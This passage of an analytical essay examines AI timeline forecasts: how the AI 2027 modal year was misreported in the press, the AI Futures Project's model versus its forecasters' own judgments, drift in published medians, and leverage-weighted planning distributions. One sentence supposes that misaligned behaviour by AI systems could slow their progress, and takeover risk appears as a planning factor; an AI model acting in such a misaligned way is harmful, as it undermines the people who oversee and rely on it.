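| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2–3 years |
| The comparison in the press | 2027, a mode | 2034, the model's date for superintelligence with Lifland's inputs | 7 years |

Less than half of the seven-year shift in the headlines reflects a change in what Kokotajlo believed. The rest comes from comparing different statistics, different forecasters and, in some articles, different milestones. The journalists were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the team's own figure of three to five years for coding automation would have justified a headline.

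The *Guardian*'s article, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, is the most interesting case because it acknowledged that the team had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. A few paragraphs later, it contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for autonomous coding and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence, as though the "most likely" label made no difference. It also quoted Kokotajlo's November post, including his statement that the authors' timelines were longer than 2027 when they published, but the quotation stopped just before "around 2030", the only date in the post that described his current view.

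The authors called the comparison wrong but accepted part of the blame, admitting that they hadn't given their new mode or their old medians much prominence. They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs, because a label right next to the graph hadn't stopped journalists from crediting the most famous member of the team.

Their correction then caused the same confusion. One commenter asked how the authors could expect AGI before a superhuman coder, when AGI is the harder milestone. The commenter had compared two rows of the new table, which gave Kokotajlo's dates as 2029 for AGI and 2030 for the coder. The reply was that 2029 was a mode and 2030 a median. Another commenter noted that the first claimed to have trained over a hundred conversational AI teams, and asked whether it was any wonder that the mass media got the predictions wrong.

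### Whether a modal year is misleading

The reader who asked Lifland in 2026 about the choice of year felt that picking the most likely one was a bit disingenuous when the two main forecasters had medians of 2028 and 2031. Lifland didn't see why, and thought using the mode was fine as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecaster's distribution and the forecaster is open about it.

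The year 2027 mostly passes the first half of this test. Alexander's description puts it at about the 20th percentile for the team. Lifland's 80% range for a superhuman coder began in 2026 and his median was 2030, so 2027 was probably inside his limits too. FutureSearch's range began in 2027, so 2027 was at around its 10th percentile and outside Lifland's limits, but FutureSearch only supplied forecasts and didn't choose the year.

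It is harder to judge whether the authors were open enough about the difference. They disclosed it on the first day, in more than one place, and nobody who read Alexander's post could accuse them of hiding it. But the title was the only part of the forecast that nearly everyone saw, and it didn't mention the difference. Readers who didn't know to check could easily miss the disclosure. They would reasonably assume from a scenario called *AI 2027*, described as its authors' best guess, that the authors expected these events in 2027.

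The reader also worried that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will conclude that these forecasters are always wrong and miss the larger point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said he had shaken his head at the title because he thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained before the launch.

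On the other side, a commenter argued that it can be more prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come sooner than they expect, even if you think it's less than 50% likely to come that soon. That is a good reason to write the scenario but a weaker reason to put the year in the title, because the argument depends on how important the risk is, and readers will take the year as a statement about probability.

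The worry about credibility looks less serious than it did in January 2026. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events seem to be unfolding about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, events set in December 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029, a delay that would hardly refute the scenario.

A different title might have helped. Kokotajlo's first choice in a team survey was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". In hindsight he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. One participant in the discussion noted that even that option came with a web address containing "2027". Another reader suggested renaming the scenario "If AI was 2027". Kokotajlo disliked this as an expensive way to repeat what the team had said from the beginning, but conceded they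 might have to do it. He said they were planning a second scenario for 2032, to represent Lifland's median.

Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 had contributed to people focusing on the timelines more than the team expected, and that he had mixed feelings about this. Some readers fixated on the exact year or were annoyed that it wasn't a median, but many others came to believe that AGI could arrive quickly, which was roughly the team's message.

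The reader who started the EA Forum exchange also wanted to know what to tell friends who ask when the AI apocalypse is coming. Ord, whose essay the thread discussed, suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American colleges do for admitted students' test scores. The reader thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more than two would.

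## Model output and personal judgment in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

*AI 2027* gave a single year and left readers to work out whose forecast it was and how much of it came from a model. Since the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project has published two forecasts for each of its forecasters. One is the output of a quantitative model that takes the person's own estimates as inputs. The other is the person's all-things-considered forecast, with reasons for any difference between the two.

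The forecasts cover a series of milestones ending in superintelligence. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the company's human researchers obsolete too. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the team's definition of AGI.

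The original version of the model starts from METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI systems can handle, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The forecaster guesses how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. The model then estimates when a company will have enough "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms and data) to reach that length. It accounts for AI speeding up research and for slower future growth in investment and hiring. After the Automated Coder arrives, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Running the model many times with inputs drawn from the forecaster's ranges gives a distribution of dates.

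### Where the forecasters departed from the model

When the AI Futures Project released the model, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but his own median was mid-2032. He thought the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He had some evidence for this, because the earlier model published with *AI 2027* had put a superhuman coder in December 2028 while he had said 2030, and by late 2025 he thought his own number looked better. The newer model also assumed that training data would improve in step with algorithms, which he suspected was a bit optimistic.

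He moved the model's date for expert-level AI (TED-AI) in the other direction. In January 2026 his median was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's, according to the AI Futures Project's record. He thought the model was too slow after the Automated Coder because it left out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy. He gave a 60% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, compared with the model's 43%. His final dates alone don't show that he thought the model was too fast before the Automated Coder and too slow after it.

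Readers can also mistake the gap between two median dates for the median time between the events. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The wait for the Automated Coder and the time from it to TED-AI both have long tails of late outcomes. When two such durations are added, the median total is longer than the sum of their medians.

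In his December notes, Kokotajlo describes a conflict between the model and his intuition that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He kept its median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

Two of his other remarks fit awkwardly with the label "all-things-considered". He wrote that he had private information pointing toward shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier in a month or three. But people shouldn't expect a credence that reflects everything they know to move in a particular direction. If he could foresee the move, his published forecast was slightly later than the one he believed.

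He also wrote that he should "err on the side of caution", which for him meant somewhat longer timelines. If he meant that he tends to overestimate the speed of progress, that is a good reason to change a credence. If he meant that forecasting too early would be worse than forecasting too late, the stakes were pushing his number later. The first reading seems more likely, because he was agreeing with Lifland, whose caution was about errors in the model.

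By August 2026 there were three sets of forecasts, because Brendan Halstead published his own for the first time. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | Change to the model's output | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | One month earlier, slightly more confident | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
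| Halstead | Less confident, with later dates more likely | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Later | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters agree fairly closely about how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, with 10th percentiles within five months of one another, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Someone planning around the early scenarios could therefore use any of the three forecasts and make much the same decisions.

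The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead felt this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The 2035 cut is more drastic because it roughly doubles the chance that the coder still won't exist by then, from just over 10% to 20%, while the 2030 cut raises the chance from 30% to 40%.

Some of his reasons supported an earlier date, including an unpublished evaluation in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, and his belief that companies would invest more than the model assumed. Others supported a later date, including the possibility that AI systems' poor judgment or misaligned behaviour would hold them back even as their technical skills improved. He didn't say how much each reason moved him, so readers can see the size of the correction but can't check it.

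For the step from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, he wrote his judgment as a rule instead. He gave each simulated future a maximum length for that step, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to stand in for the chip research that the model omits. Each future also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. Anyone who disagrees can change the rule and rerun the model.

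### The judgment inside the model

The model's output isn't free of personal judgment either, since the authors say that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses. In August they added two new ways of dating the Automated Coder, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project also published a simplified version of the uplift method that readers can work through by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

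months until Automated Coder = T × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is 2 today, that an Automated Coder exists once uplift reaches 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt sensed that uplift was growing more slowly. With 3.6 months, the simple model would have given late November 2027, about six months earlier. Because this deference affected an input to the model, comparing the model's output with Kokotajlo's personal forecast would not reveal it.

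Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods, using task lengths, uplift and revenue, gave almost the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. He called the answers independent. The methods do use different data, but the same person guessed the inputs for each, and someone with a rough date in mind may choose inputs that lead to it. The authors acknowledged this problem in a footnote. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his.

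Lifland had been more careful with an earlier input, the rate at which longer tasks get easier for AI to learn. He told AXRP that he first judged the relative difficulty of various jumps in task length without knowing what his answers would imply, then fitted the curve to them as well as he could. This seems a good precaution, because someone who doesn't know which date an answer leads to can't nudge it toward the date they are planning for.

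The errors the team corrected in December 2025 show why this could matter. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model's date for a superhuman coder was five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress, which fell partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. About one year each came from new input estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power needed for experiments.

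All of these changes made the date later, as one would expect if people writing a story about 2027 had unconsciously favoured assumptions that made 2027 plausible. But this is weak evidence of such bias, because the list is an explanation of why the date moved later and so would naturally contain changes in that direction. By November 2026 the team had also concluded that the new model was too slow.

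### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The August update also clarified what the authors were forecasting. They had never been very clear about whether they were predicting when the milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, without slowdowns such as government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. As recently as that January, the team had defined its all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of what would happen in the world.

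From August on, every forecast is conditional on the fastest feasible pace. The AI Futures Project thinks this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are, and it stated the condition beside its main chart.

A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI development can differ greatly from the forecaster's overall credence. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down and a 20% chance if governments do, and she gives a 75% chance that nobody will. Her credence in AGI by 2030 is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 50%. If she publishes 60% and readers overlook the condition, they will think she is ten percentage points more confident than she is, although she hasn't misstated anything.

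There are good reasons to plan as though nobody will slow down. People working on AI safety want to be ready in time for the fastest case, and people arguing for a pause need to describe what will happen without one. A forecast conditional on no slowdown gives the full-speed scenario all of the decision weight, however likely it is. This is harmless as long as the condition is stated. If the condition is left out, the planning assumption looks like a belief, and readers can't correct the mistake without knowing the forecaster's probability of a slowdown and their timeline if one happens. The effect on the number readers remember is the same as that of drift, even though the forecaster hasn't multiplied by leverage or changed their mind.

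Changing whether a forecast allows for slowdowns can also distort comparisons over time. If an author allowed for slowdowns in April but not in August, their date would have moved earlier with no new evidence about AI. The effect was probably small, since the authors say they had given the question little thought, but the update reported only slightly shorter timelines, so even a small effect could account for part of the change.

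In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The rest of the post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omitted that condition. The post also called for an urgent pause or slowdown. If developers took that advice, the title would turn out wrong, but the forecast would not have been tested.

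Other writers simplified the forecast further. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli, who thinks the forecast is too aggressive, reported the 35–65% range accurately but then summarized it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. Patel, who had just put Kokotajlo's chance for the years before 2029 above 50%, wrote, "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year." Both summaries replace TED-AI with superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, and omit the condition. Kokotajlo may well be at the upper end of the range, since his co-authors call him the most bullish of them, but 65% on a conditional forecast is far from the certainty that "of course" implies.

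### The published medians as a test for drift

The project has also reconstructed how its two leading forecasters' medians for AGI changed over time. Few forecasters have left such a long record in which to look for drift.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
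| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

If working on early scenarios draws people toward them, their medians should shift earlier during that work, even when little is happening in AI. Kokotajlo spent 2024 and early 2025 writing a detailed story about 2027, but his median shifted later by about three years between January 2024 and January 2026. He thought he probably found Lifland and Jurkovic's argument for a later date convincing because events, such as the slowdown in gains from ever-larger training runs, had already shaped his intuitions.

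His earlier moves are harder to interpret. The 2070 and 2050 medians are guesses based on the 30% and then 40% probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 figure comes from a statement about the "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of the apparent 20-year jump in 2020 may come from comparing answers to different questions. The record also links his move from 2029 to 2027 to his joining OpenAI, which one entry dates to early 2022 and the next to late 2022. Joining an AI company brings new evidence and new colleagues at the same time, and either could have changed his median.

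Lifland worked on the same story as Kokotajlo, and his median moved in the direction expected from drift, falling from 2038 to 2031 between January 2024 and April 2025. He gave good reasons for the later part of this change. Early versions of the timelines model gave dates sooner than he expected, and AI systems did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

He wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he moved his median from 2050 to 2038, though he suspected it was because of faster progress, such as GPT-4. He had also forgotten why he moved it from 2038 to 2035, but said the reason was at least partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines." These two steps account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median shortened between 2021 and April 2025.

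Spending time with people who have shorter timelines can provide evidence, since they may know things or have good arguments. But in 2021 Lifland was applying the rule that people in AI safety are biased or selected toward short timelines, and three years later contact with such people shortened his own. He may have been right to relax the rule, because in the meantime he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Still, his recollection would be much the same if his views had drifted because other people emphasized early AGI.

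Then his median went back up, to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift", the finding that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. It reached 2035 that November, when the new model's early results came in. If his beliefs had simply been drifting toward his plans, he wouldn't have made his forecast four years later when he found errors in his own work.

Forecasts moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had found that the length of task AI systems could handle was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

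The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the team did. The team reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count a little in its favour. The logic is sound, but any drift that has already occurred in those researchers' views carries over into the team's forecasts.

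It helps to check whether people with no particular investment in early AGI also changed their minds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Given these results, shorter timelines in 2026 need no special explanation.

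A shift of a few months in a forecaster's informal median may not be evidence of drift, because simply thinking harder can change the dates. In the LessWrong comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then examined his numbers more closely and found that he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

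The record rules out the simple hypothesis that the medians of people who plan for early AGI only move earlier, but it can't show much more. It covers two men in the same organisation who influence each other's numbers. It also tracks only the median, so it could miss a growing belief in very early AGI if belief in very late AGI grew too. Most importantly, neither man recorded what share of his planning went to each scenario, so nobody can measure whether his credences moved closer to his decision weights.

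The forecasts changed more in November 2026 than at any other time since Lifland and Kokotajlo began publishing paired forecasts. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had been January 2030. Three months later, he and his co-authors all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027. The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

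They made a nearly textbook update, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress that much. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May 2026 to be only 1.2, which matched their view of the spring, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The calculation does not depend on how useful anyone's work would be if AGI came early.

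It depends on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, came to think people were updating too quickly. He suspects part of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. He also argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research, and should not change the mind of anyone who expects the step from there to TED-AI to be slow because companies lack data from other fields.

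## Publishing a leverage-weighted timeline beside the probabilities

Kokotajlo and Lifland recorded their medians but not their planning shares. Trevor Levin published shares of this kind in 2026 in *Timelines to what?*, a piece in Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He proposed that people plan around a "DIAL distribution" (decision importance, adjusted for leverage) and published the inputs to his own.

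Levin objects to treating a timeline as a deadline after which nothing anyone has done will matter. He expects the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future to fall in the years before and after the major milestones. People have probably made some already. Others will come around the arrival of AI that could cause human extinction, and if humanity survives that, it will still have to decide what to do with the technology. To build a DIAL distribution, a forecaster estimates how much of this importance falls in each period, then adjusts each estimate for how much good a person's work would do in that period.

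### From 15% to 44%

Levin gives the probabilities for AI separately. He mostly defers to Greenblatt, whose timelines imply a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt expects the important decisions to come noticeably later than that. In a conversation with Levin, he endorsed putting roughly 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

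Levin then gives the period before 2029 a leverage multiplier of three and the period after 2036 a multiplier of one third, both relative to 2029–2036.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.450 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.133 | 13% |

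The products add up to 1.033, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. This is the usual formula for decision weights, but with importance shares in place of credences. The substitution makes a large difference. If Levin had applied his multipliers to Greenblatt's probabilities, the months up to September 2028 alone would have received at least half the weight. They would have scored 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the remaining 75% could have scored at most 0.75, because its multipliers are one or less.

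The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation, as Levin admits. He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, and he wrote that "quite possibly these are totally wrong". He kept them because the arguments for raising and lowering them seemed about equally good.

The two columns he multiplies also don't match, because the importance shares describe calendar periods and the multipliers describe "worlds" in which powerful AI arrives in those periods. Some decisions governments make before 2029, such as chip export rules, may matter most if powerful AI arrives in 2035. The usual reasons for high leverage in early worlds, such as how few people will have had time to prepare, don't obviously apply to those decisions.

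Importance and leverage can also overlap. Levin bases the multiplier of three on neglect and on how much easier early worlds are to plan for. Greenblatt gives another reason, that short timelines are riskier and most work does more good in riskier worlds. But the risk also makes the decisions more important, so anyone who adopted Levin's format and raised both numbers because of the same risk would count it twice.

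### Trying other multipliers

Because Levin printed the inputs, anyone can replace them. The table keeps Greenblatt's importance shares and changes only the leverage.

| Multipliers, from earliest period to latest | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/3 | 34% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
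| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1/3 | 56% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

Someone who thinks early work is twice as valuable would put about a third of their effort into the years before 2029, and someone who thinks it is five times as valuable would put in more than half. The last row reverses Levin's multipliers, which leaves almost nothing for the early years. That weighting might suit someone whose work needs decades to produce results.

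The importance shares matter about as much. With Levin's multipliers and the later periods kept in the same proportions, an early importance share of 10% gives an early DIAL share of 33%, and one of 25% gives 59%. Greenblatt's 15% came from a conversation, with no published model behind it, so an error of 5 or 10 percentage points seems quite possible.

Even so, a decision can be much more stable than the distribution behind it. Levin gives the example of a person choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. After the degree, each year of work through 2036 would be 40% more valuable. If this person assumes that AI will transform the world at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work at 1.4 times the value.

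Under Greenblatt's importance shares, the degree scores slightly higher than the job. Starting work at once covers the 60 points of importance that fall before 2037. The student misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 from the rest. If the early years count three times as much, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63, so Levin advises against the degree. "It's better to show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose," he writes. He is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's course and says he probably won't go back.

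The job is the better choice whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, so a person could think Levin's estimate was twice too high and still take the job. But if the degree doubled the value of each later year, the two options would tie even at a multiplier of three. A prospective student who has read the calculation, and not just a recommendation or the 44%, can see that they should probably worry less about whether the right multiplier is two or four and more about how much the degree would help.

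### Quoting the 44% alone

Drift starts when readers mistake a leverage-weighted figure for a probability. If someone repeats only that 44% falls before 2029, the most natural reading is that powerful AI has a 44% chance of arriving before then, which is far above the 25% by September 2028 that Levin was deferring to.

A reader who knows that 44% is a decision weight and has all four multipliers can divide them out to recover 15%, but that is an importance share, not a probability. A reader who remembers only "three times" and assumes a multiplier of one everywhere else gets 21%, which is neither. Greenblatt's 25% can't be calculated from the 44%, because Levin printed the 25% nearby but didn't use it to produce the 44%.

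The misreading would also be hard to notice. If the weight is spread evenly within each period, the median of the DIAL distribution is around January 2030. Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI research is March 2031, about 14 months later. Someone who said "my median is 2030" after reading Levin's post would sound like any other forecaster with fairly short timelines, although the median of the importance shares is the end of 2034.

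A combined number would be even less helpful for following someone's views over time. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%, largely because AI systems had become so good at big software engineering (SWE) tasks with easy-to-check results. If the early scenario has a leverage of three and everything else has a leverage of one, this change raises the early scenario's decision weight from 35% to about 55%. Someone who kept the probability at 15% but raised the leverage from three to seven would report the same rise. Publishing the two factors side by side shows whether the probability or the leverage changed.

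Greenblatt called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they might well change if he thought about them more. The inputs to a DIAL distribution can therefore shift by several points without any news. Publishing all the factors more often makes it easier to tell these ordinary fluctuations from a steady movement toward the weights.

### A planning quantity with the name of a forecast

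Levin would go further than publishing the DIAL distribution beside the probabilities. He calls it "the key timeline" and thinks the default answer to "timelines to what?" should be "when the most important decisions ...". He vaguely remembers the philosopher William MacAskill suggesting timelines to "the crucial year", but he thinks the important decisions could take much more or less than a year.

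He has a point about the usual answers, because forecasters argue over definitions of AGI when most of their listeners want to know how long they have to do something useful. Ord made a similar choice in his essay for Forethought, where he forecasts transformative AI because he wants to know when work on AI needs to have had its effect. He defines it roughly as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that has doubled the pace of science and technology. When an EA Forum commenter objected that nobody could say exactly when that threshold had been crossed, Ord replied that a more precise milestone would require another forecast of how it related to what matters.

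Ord still reports a probability. He chose the event with planning in mind, then estimated how likely it was by each date. Levin's importance shares are similar, if fuzzier, in that they estimate when certain decisions will happen. The leverage multiplier is a different kind of quantity because it depends on the person making the forecast. If an AI company employee and a high-school student with identical credences each gave a DIAL distribution when asked for their timelines, they would seem to disagree about AI.

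A third person who deferred to both and averaged their answers would be averaging two career situations. Nobody could score the answers later, either. In 2040 people may agree on when AI research became fully automated, but they will hardly be able to check whether 44% of the leverage-adjusted importance fell before 2029.

The acronym offers some protection, since people who hear "my DIAL distribution" may ask what that is. The danger is that it becomes the default answer to a question people have always answered with probabilities. It seems better to ask for both the probabilities and the DIAL distribution, and to keep the word "timelines" for beliefs.

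Few readers left comments showing how they understood the proposal. The EA Forum's copy of the Multiplier post had no comments. Under the original, a recent graduate who already had a master's degree wrote that the specific numbers were very clarifying for choosing between work with earlier benefits and work with later ones. That reader used the distribution as Levin intended, but was facing almost exactly the decision in his example.

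### Leaving the probability out

MacAskill and Mia Taylor took nearly the opposite approach in Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, which assigns no probabilities to its three dates for fully automated AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045). Readers can't mistake their numbers for a forecast, but they need their own credences before they can plan.

They also split leverage into two kinds. A person can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and the value of doing so is

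(reduction in takeover risk) × (value of the future if there is no takeover).

Or a person can improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI. The value of that work is

(improvement in the future) × (probability of avoiding a takeover).

Most arguments about timelines consider only the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. A value of one would mean a future close to the best possible.

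| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor is four or five times as optimistic as MacAskill for 2027, mostly because she gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values will have power, compared with his 16%. Most of this disagreement cancels out when they compare dates. They estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, a range based on 29% from her numbers and 54% from his. Because they published every factor, readers can see that one of the deepest disagreements in the note hardly affects the conclusion.

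Readers can also check the multiplication. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. If the factors are right, the 2035 case is worth about 75% more than the 2045 case on her numbers, rather than the 93% in the note. The discrepancy doesn't change anything important, but a reader who had seen only the final ratio couldn't have found it.

MacAskill and Taylor don't trust the results much. They had expected the future to look best with long timelines, but changed their minds mainly because China seemed more likely to lead AI development in that case. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured short timelines. They think the useful lesson is that the calculation should include the value of the future.

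It does affect how to read Levin's multiplier of three. If the multiplier is meant to cover everything about the value of early work, then a person trying to prevent a takeover would need to reduce risk by about 3.9 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case on Taylor's estimates, and 4.6 times as much on MacAskill's. If the importance shares already include the value of the future, three times as much is enough. Levin's definitions allow both readings.

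### Planning by percentile

Delaney separates belief from planning in another way. He holds the probability distribution fixed, asks how far toward its early or late end people should lean, and recommends the 30th percentile. He also put the question to EA Forum readers with a slider.

A percentile is useful because it expresses a lean toward early scenarios without implying any particular credence. Two people with medians of 2030 and 2045 can both plan for their 30th percentiles, and a listener can't mistake "30th percentile" for a date. The median of Levin's distribution, around January 2030, falls just below the 40th percentile of Greenblatt's timeline for automated AI research, assuming steady odds between the two dates he gives. It falls at about the 22nd percentile of the importance shares. Delaney's answer lies between these two percentiles, so Levin and Delaney may disagree less than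 "44% before 2029" and "30th percentile" would suggest on their own.

Delaney concedes that the slider is very simplistic and that people should weigh their impact across all timelines. A commenter on his newsletter wanted a table with kinds of work as rows, periods as columns and a rough leverage rating in each cell, even if only high, medium or low. The table would show which projects look good whenever AI arrives, and it would avoid relying on a single multiplier, which is always wrong for somebody.

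Another reader of the poll questioned whether to think in terms of leverage. If timelines are long, the reader argued, people lose little by doing the work later, so they should do the short-timelines work now and the long-timelines work afterwards. Delaney had already listed this as a reason to lean early, except for work that people can't rush at the end, such as building a community. MacAskill and Taylor make the same exception.

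### Hedging and betting

The argument for giving extra weight to early dates predates the current debate over AI timelines. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that people trying to reduce threats to humanity's survival should, all else being equal, prefer to work on risks that might come early. We don't know when we will face each risk, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the risks in the future, too late to help with the early ones.

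Greenblatt applied similar reasoning to AI in his reply to Ord. Besides neglect, risk and predictability, he mentioned that people tend to think more practically about near events. He estimated about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and about a 50% chance within five. He also expected work on short timelines to remain useful if AI came later, and thought that work on long timelines would in practice be less useful if AI came sooner. He therefore concluded that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour available, should focus on short timelines.

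A reader doubted that such work does little harm in longer timelines. The reader wrote that AI companies also reason that powerful AI could come soon and that they had better be at the forefront when it does, and that by acting on this reasoning they help bring it sooner. A leverage multiplier can't account for this effect, because using one assumes that the work doesn't change the probabilities.

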